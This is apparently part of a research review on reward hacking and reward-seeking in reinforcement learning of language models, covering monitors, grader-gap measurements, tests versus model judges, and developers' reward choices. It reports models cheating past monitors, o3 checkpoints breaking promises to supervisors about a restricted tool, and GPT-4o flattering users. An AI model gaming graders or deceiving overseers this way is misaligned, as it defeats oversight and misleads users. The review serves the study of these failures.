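A common way to prevent cheating is to have a monitor, such as a language model, look for cheats and to subtract reward when it finds one. But this makes the monitor part of the reward, and Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that a policy can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine the updates from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments,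 this also removed cheats that the monitor had not detected, while the policy still learned the intended task. So far they have tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

### Following the grader instead of the developer

A model can also exploit rewards more generally by working out what its grader will reward and doing that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A program that blindly repeats a trick, with no representation of a grader, is reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking without hacking if it considers faking a test result, concludes that the grader would detect it, and solves the task properly. Its output is what the developer wanted, but it might cheat if it expected to go undetected.

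Reward-seeking is hard to measure because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards one behavior and the developer prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They used fine-tuning instead of prompts because capable models may disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognize a test.

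Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

where the rate is how often a copy shows behavior f, and the other party wants the opposite in each case. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the developer has a gap of −100.

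They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
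|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. The larger gap therefore comes mostly from how sharply its behavior changed when it believed honesty would earn the reward. A second honesty evaluation, on falsifying official reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as the type of quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. The average gap in the grader's favor grew during training, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to the documents.

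Another check used a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 with a weaker tendency to cheat. These results suggest that the measure tracks a real tendency to cheat, and that training on exploitable rewards can strengthen it.

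The o3 trend comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the trend. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that training on verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

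Variety in training tasks may explain some of the difference between models. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that with enough diversity, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that in every environment, a local trick starts out 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and both earn the same reward. Suppose the whole training budget multiplies the odds of any consistently rewarded behavior by 400. With one environment, both grow equally and the trick stays 100 times as common. With ten environments, each local trick gets a tenth of the budget, so its odds grow only 1.8 times. Reasoning about the grader is rewarded in all ten, so its odds grow 400 times and it ends up about twice as common as any of the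 tricks.

If real training works this way, that is awkward for developers, because adding more varied tasks is also a standard way to stop a policy from relying on narrow tricks. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. These measurements would let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

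None of this research compares policies trained on tests with policies trained on judges. A model can reason about either kind of grader, so the o3 results are not evidence that a judge would be the safer reward.

### Repairing a test and repairing a judge

The two kinds of reward differ more clearly in how developers can respond to a fault. A person can read a test or a specification, see what it fails to require, and fix or discard it, as Tan did with the Dafny tasks. Developers can also test the checker itself before using it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CUA-SWE* for 105 tasks in which an agent repairs software it can also see and operate on screen. Each checker had to reject the original faulty program, accept a known correct repair, and reject several plausible but incomplete repairs.

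In one task, clearing a form's date field should remove the selected date, but typing an invalid date should leave the earlier selection in place. A careless repair might remove the date in both cases, so the researchers made sure the checker would reject that repair. A separate check confirms that the agent changed only what the task allows, which guards against tampering.

A judge's fault is spread across the weights of a model rather than confined to one place, and a developer sees it only through the answers that the model wrongly accepts. The earlier experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues' retraining, Liu and colleagues' rewritten instructions, and Lyu and colleagues' rules against individual tricks all failed to fully repair a judge.

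Tests are also easier to protect from tampering than a judge is. A trainer can keep the tests out of the agent's reach and run them on a clean copy of the project. A judge has to read the policy's answer, so the answer could always influence its verdict.

Tests have less of an advantage when there are too many to read, and the errors that Zhu and Kang found in database examples show how many mistakes can go unnoticed. Fixing a test also protects only one task, while retraining a judge can make it more reliable on every prompt at once. Someone has to notice a fault before it can be fixed. In Tan's first run, the reward rose to 58.1%, as it would have if the models had been learning to write correct programs, and only reading the programs revealed that they weren't.

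## Which rewards developers report using

Some of the companies that train the largest models describe in technical reports how they chose between tests and judges. Few academic groups can train models at this scale. The reports show which rewards developers trusted enough to use. They are weaker evidence of which rewards work best, because developers rarely train a second large model that differs only in its reward. Companies also have little reason to describe failed runs.

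### Rules for reasoning, reward models for the rest

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using rules and test cases to assign rewards wherever it could, because a policy cannot easily manipulate them. For everything else it used a reward model, which compared free-form answers with a reference answer and rated creative writing without one.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic using only rule-based rewards. They added a score for accuracy, checked against an answer key or test cases, to a score for marking off the reasoning in the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining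 them would take more computation and complicate the process.

Language models still helped to build the checks. For 7,655 contest problems without public test cases, an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate them. The researchers used known correct submissions to remove faulty tests, then kept tests that caught incorrect submissions. They also had DeepSeek-V3 judge some answers that rules could not check, but used its verdicts to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. A judge's mistakes are less dangerous there because the policy does not have thousands of training steps to find and repeat them.

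R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one answer, so for the final model, R1, the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. To test this reward, they trained a 7B model with and without it. The reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. The researchers accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable answers.

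To train R1 to handle general requests as well, the researchers trained two reward models. One learned to score helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 had compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the model would not learn to prefer long ones. The other model learned to score safety from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe.

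The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but the researchers used these preference rewards only in the final 400 because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The paper's supplement plots one such case, in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. The reward had stopped tracking programming ability, but the answers had not necessarily become less helpful, since the policy may just have been losing a skill that the reward did not measure.

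R1's scores before and after the last stage suggest that 400 steps were few enough to avoid this decline.

| Benchmark | Graded by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Language model | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Language model | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval, strict | Programs | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Tests | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Tests | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 | Answer key | 78.1 | 79.8 |

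The stage also included reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, which may have offset any harm from the reward models. The large gain on Arena-Hard is not fully independent evidence of helpfulness, because DeepSeek-V3 used Arena-Hard's prompt format when it compared answers for the reward model's training data. The policy may have partly learned to write answers that score well under that prompt.

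### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had learned to please users too much. It flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

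OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An added reward can change which answer training favors, even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward and the main reward makes up the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.06. If user ratings make up 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.01, and training starts to favor it.

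OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also had positive results, but such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one was a poor check on a model trained on the same kind of rating. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

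OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed. OpenAI still considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

### A model that judges its own answers

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, describes a wider mixture of rewards in its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). It used unit tests for programming contests and for software tasks taken from GitHub, and could run more than 10,000 isolated environments at once. For instruction following, programs checked simple constraints such as length, and a judge assessed the subtler ones. Moonshot used an additional check to detect false claims of having followed the instructions, and another judge to detect factual claims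 that the context did not support. It uses the term "verifiable rewards" loosely enough to include these judged tasks.

For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 judged its own answers by comparing them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics described the general qualities Moonshot wanted, some were meant to prevent reward hacking, and others were written by human annotators for particular tasks. The model first learned from preference data how to judge answers, during supervised fine-tuning.

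Moonshot then kept training the judge during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest answers to tasks with verifiable rewards. For example, if only one of two programs passes its tests, the judge can learn to prefer that program. Moonshot wanted the judge to improve along with the policy and to apply what it learned to tasks without a checkable answer.

This addresses the problem, described earlier, that a judge can become less accurate as the policy's answers change. But test results can correct only some of a judge's faults. They can be used to train it not to overrate a broken program that comes with a confident explanation, but they provide little evidence about whether it overrates sentimental poems.

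On July 17, 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by human users. These votes are better evidence of its quality than its 85.0% win rate in creative writing on Arena-Hard v2, because the small policy from Liu, Yu and colleagues fooled that benchmark's judge. Still, the votes reflect everything that went into the model, so they do not show how much self-judging helped. Moonshot also penalized answers that exceeded a token budget, which made length a less effective way to impress a judge.

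### Grading whole proofs

DeepSeek itself moved beyond rule-based rewards in mathematics. A policy can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model, which they call a verifier, to grade entire proofs. The verifier lists a proof's flaws and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong.

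The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. They trained the verifier by reinforcement learning. If its output had the right format, it received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

Under this reward, if a mathematician gives a proof 0.5, the verifier earns full reward for also giving it 0.5, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To prevent this, the researchers added a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They trained it on verifier reports that mathematicians had graded. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade supported by an invented flaw can earn nothing.

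The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the meta-verifier both rewarded and measured this quality, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

The policy that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. Its reward, if the format is correct, is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

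where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score, and m is the quality of its self-assessment, from 0 to 1. The table shows the rewards for reporting a proof's true score, with m equal to 1, and for claiming that the proof is perfect.

| Verifier's score | Policy reports the same score | Policy claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
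| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

A policy that cannot solve a problem therefore receives a higher reward if its output acknowledges this. The highest reward comes from finding and fixing flaws before submitting the proof, provided that the verifier can recognize those flaws.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. To label these without mathematicians, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof. If one run has a 10% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, eight independent runs have a 57% chance of detecting it at least once, and 64 runs have a 99.9% chance. More runs also make a false alarm more likely. If each run has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof, 64 runs will produce at least one false alarm 96% of the time.

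The meta-verifier checked each reported flaw several times, and the researchers accepted a report only if most checks confirmed it. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or a score of 1 if no reported flaw was confirmed. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labeling, and its labels agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks.

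More readings help only if each one has some chance of finding the flaw. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, all 64 readings will miss it, the proof will be labeled correct, and the next verifier will learn to miss it too.

The final results suggest that such blind spots were not a major problem on competition mathematics. Mathematicians graded the model's best proofs, which came from a long search guided by its own verification. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Every proof of a fully solved problem passed all 64 verification attempts, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its work. The mathematicians' grades are stronger evidence than the model's lead on 91 in-house problems, which its own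 verifier graded. They show that a learned grader can support excellent results, but there was no matched run to measure how much the meta-verifier or the self-grading reward contributed.

### Practice in 2026

DeepSeek took self-judging further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, it stopped using reward models that return only a number. The policy now grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek still recommends rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. By then it could run hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once, whereas slow evaluations had limited R1's reinforcement learning on software engineering.

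| Report | Tasks with checkable outcomes | Tasks that a model grades |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) | Mathematics, programming and logic | Helpfulness and safety, using separate reward models |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (July 2025) | Mathematics, science, logic, programming and simple instructions | Subtler instructions, support for factual claims, safety, writing and open-ended questions |
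| *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) | None beyond the output format | Whole proofs |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) | Tasks that are easy to verify | Tasks that are hard to verify, graded by the policy using rubrics |

R1, Kimi K2 and V4 all rely on running code to reward programming, which is more cautious than the experiments require. CodeScaler's reward model matched unit tests on contest problems, and SWE-RM improved a software agent when combined with tests. Running code makes sense for a company that already has the infrastructure, because it saves less by avoiding tests. However, Anthropic's study of its own production environments showed that tests do not remove the risk of reward hacking.

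Experiments also support updating a judge on the policy's latest answers, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek did for its proof verifier. Limiting the number of training steps with a reward model, as DeepSeek did for R1, is a form of early stopping. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, early stopping worked as well as a drift penalty.

Controlled evidence does not support letting the policy judge itself. DeepSeek says that using one model as both policy and judge makes scoring highly robust and reduces the need for human labels, but its description of the method gives no comparison with a separate judge. Zhou's self-judging model accepted more of its own answers without becoming more accurate, but it had little room to reason and was not trained as a judge, so V4 may well do better. A fair test would train the same policy twice, once with a separate judge and once with itself as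 the judge, then have people compare the answers. Better judging would not fix a rubric that leaves out important faults, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found with medical answers.

DeepSeek also changed how it combines rewards. R1's last stage trained one policy on reasoning and preference rewards together. For V4, the company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with its own rewards. It then trained a single model to match the word probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that the single model generated. This approach may prevent the conflict reported in R1's supplement, where a helpfulness reward rose as programming performance fell. But the final model can copy any trick a specialist learned for getting high scores from its judge, even though the final model is never rewarded for using it.
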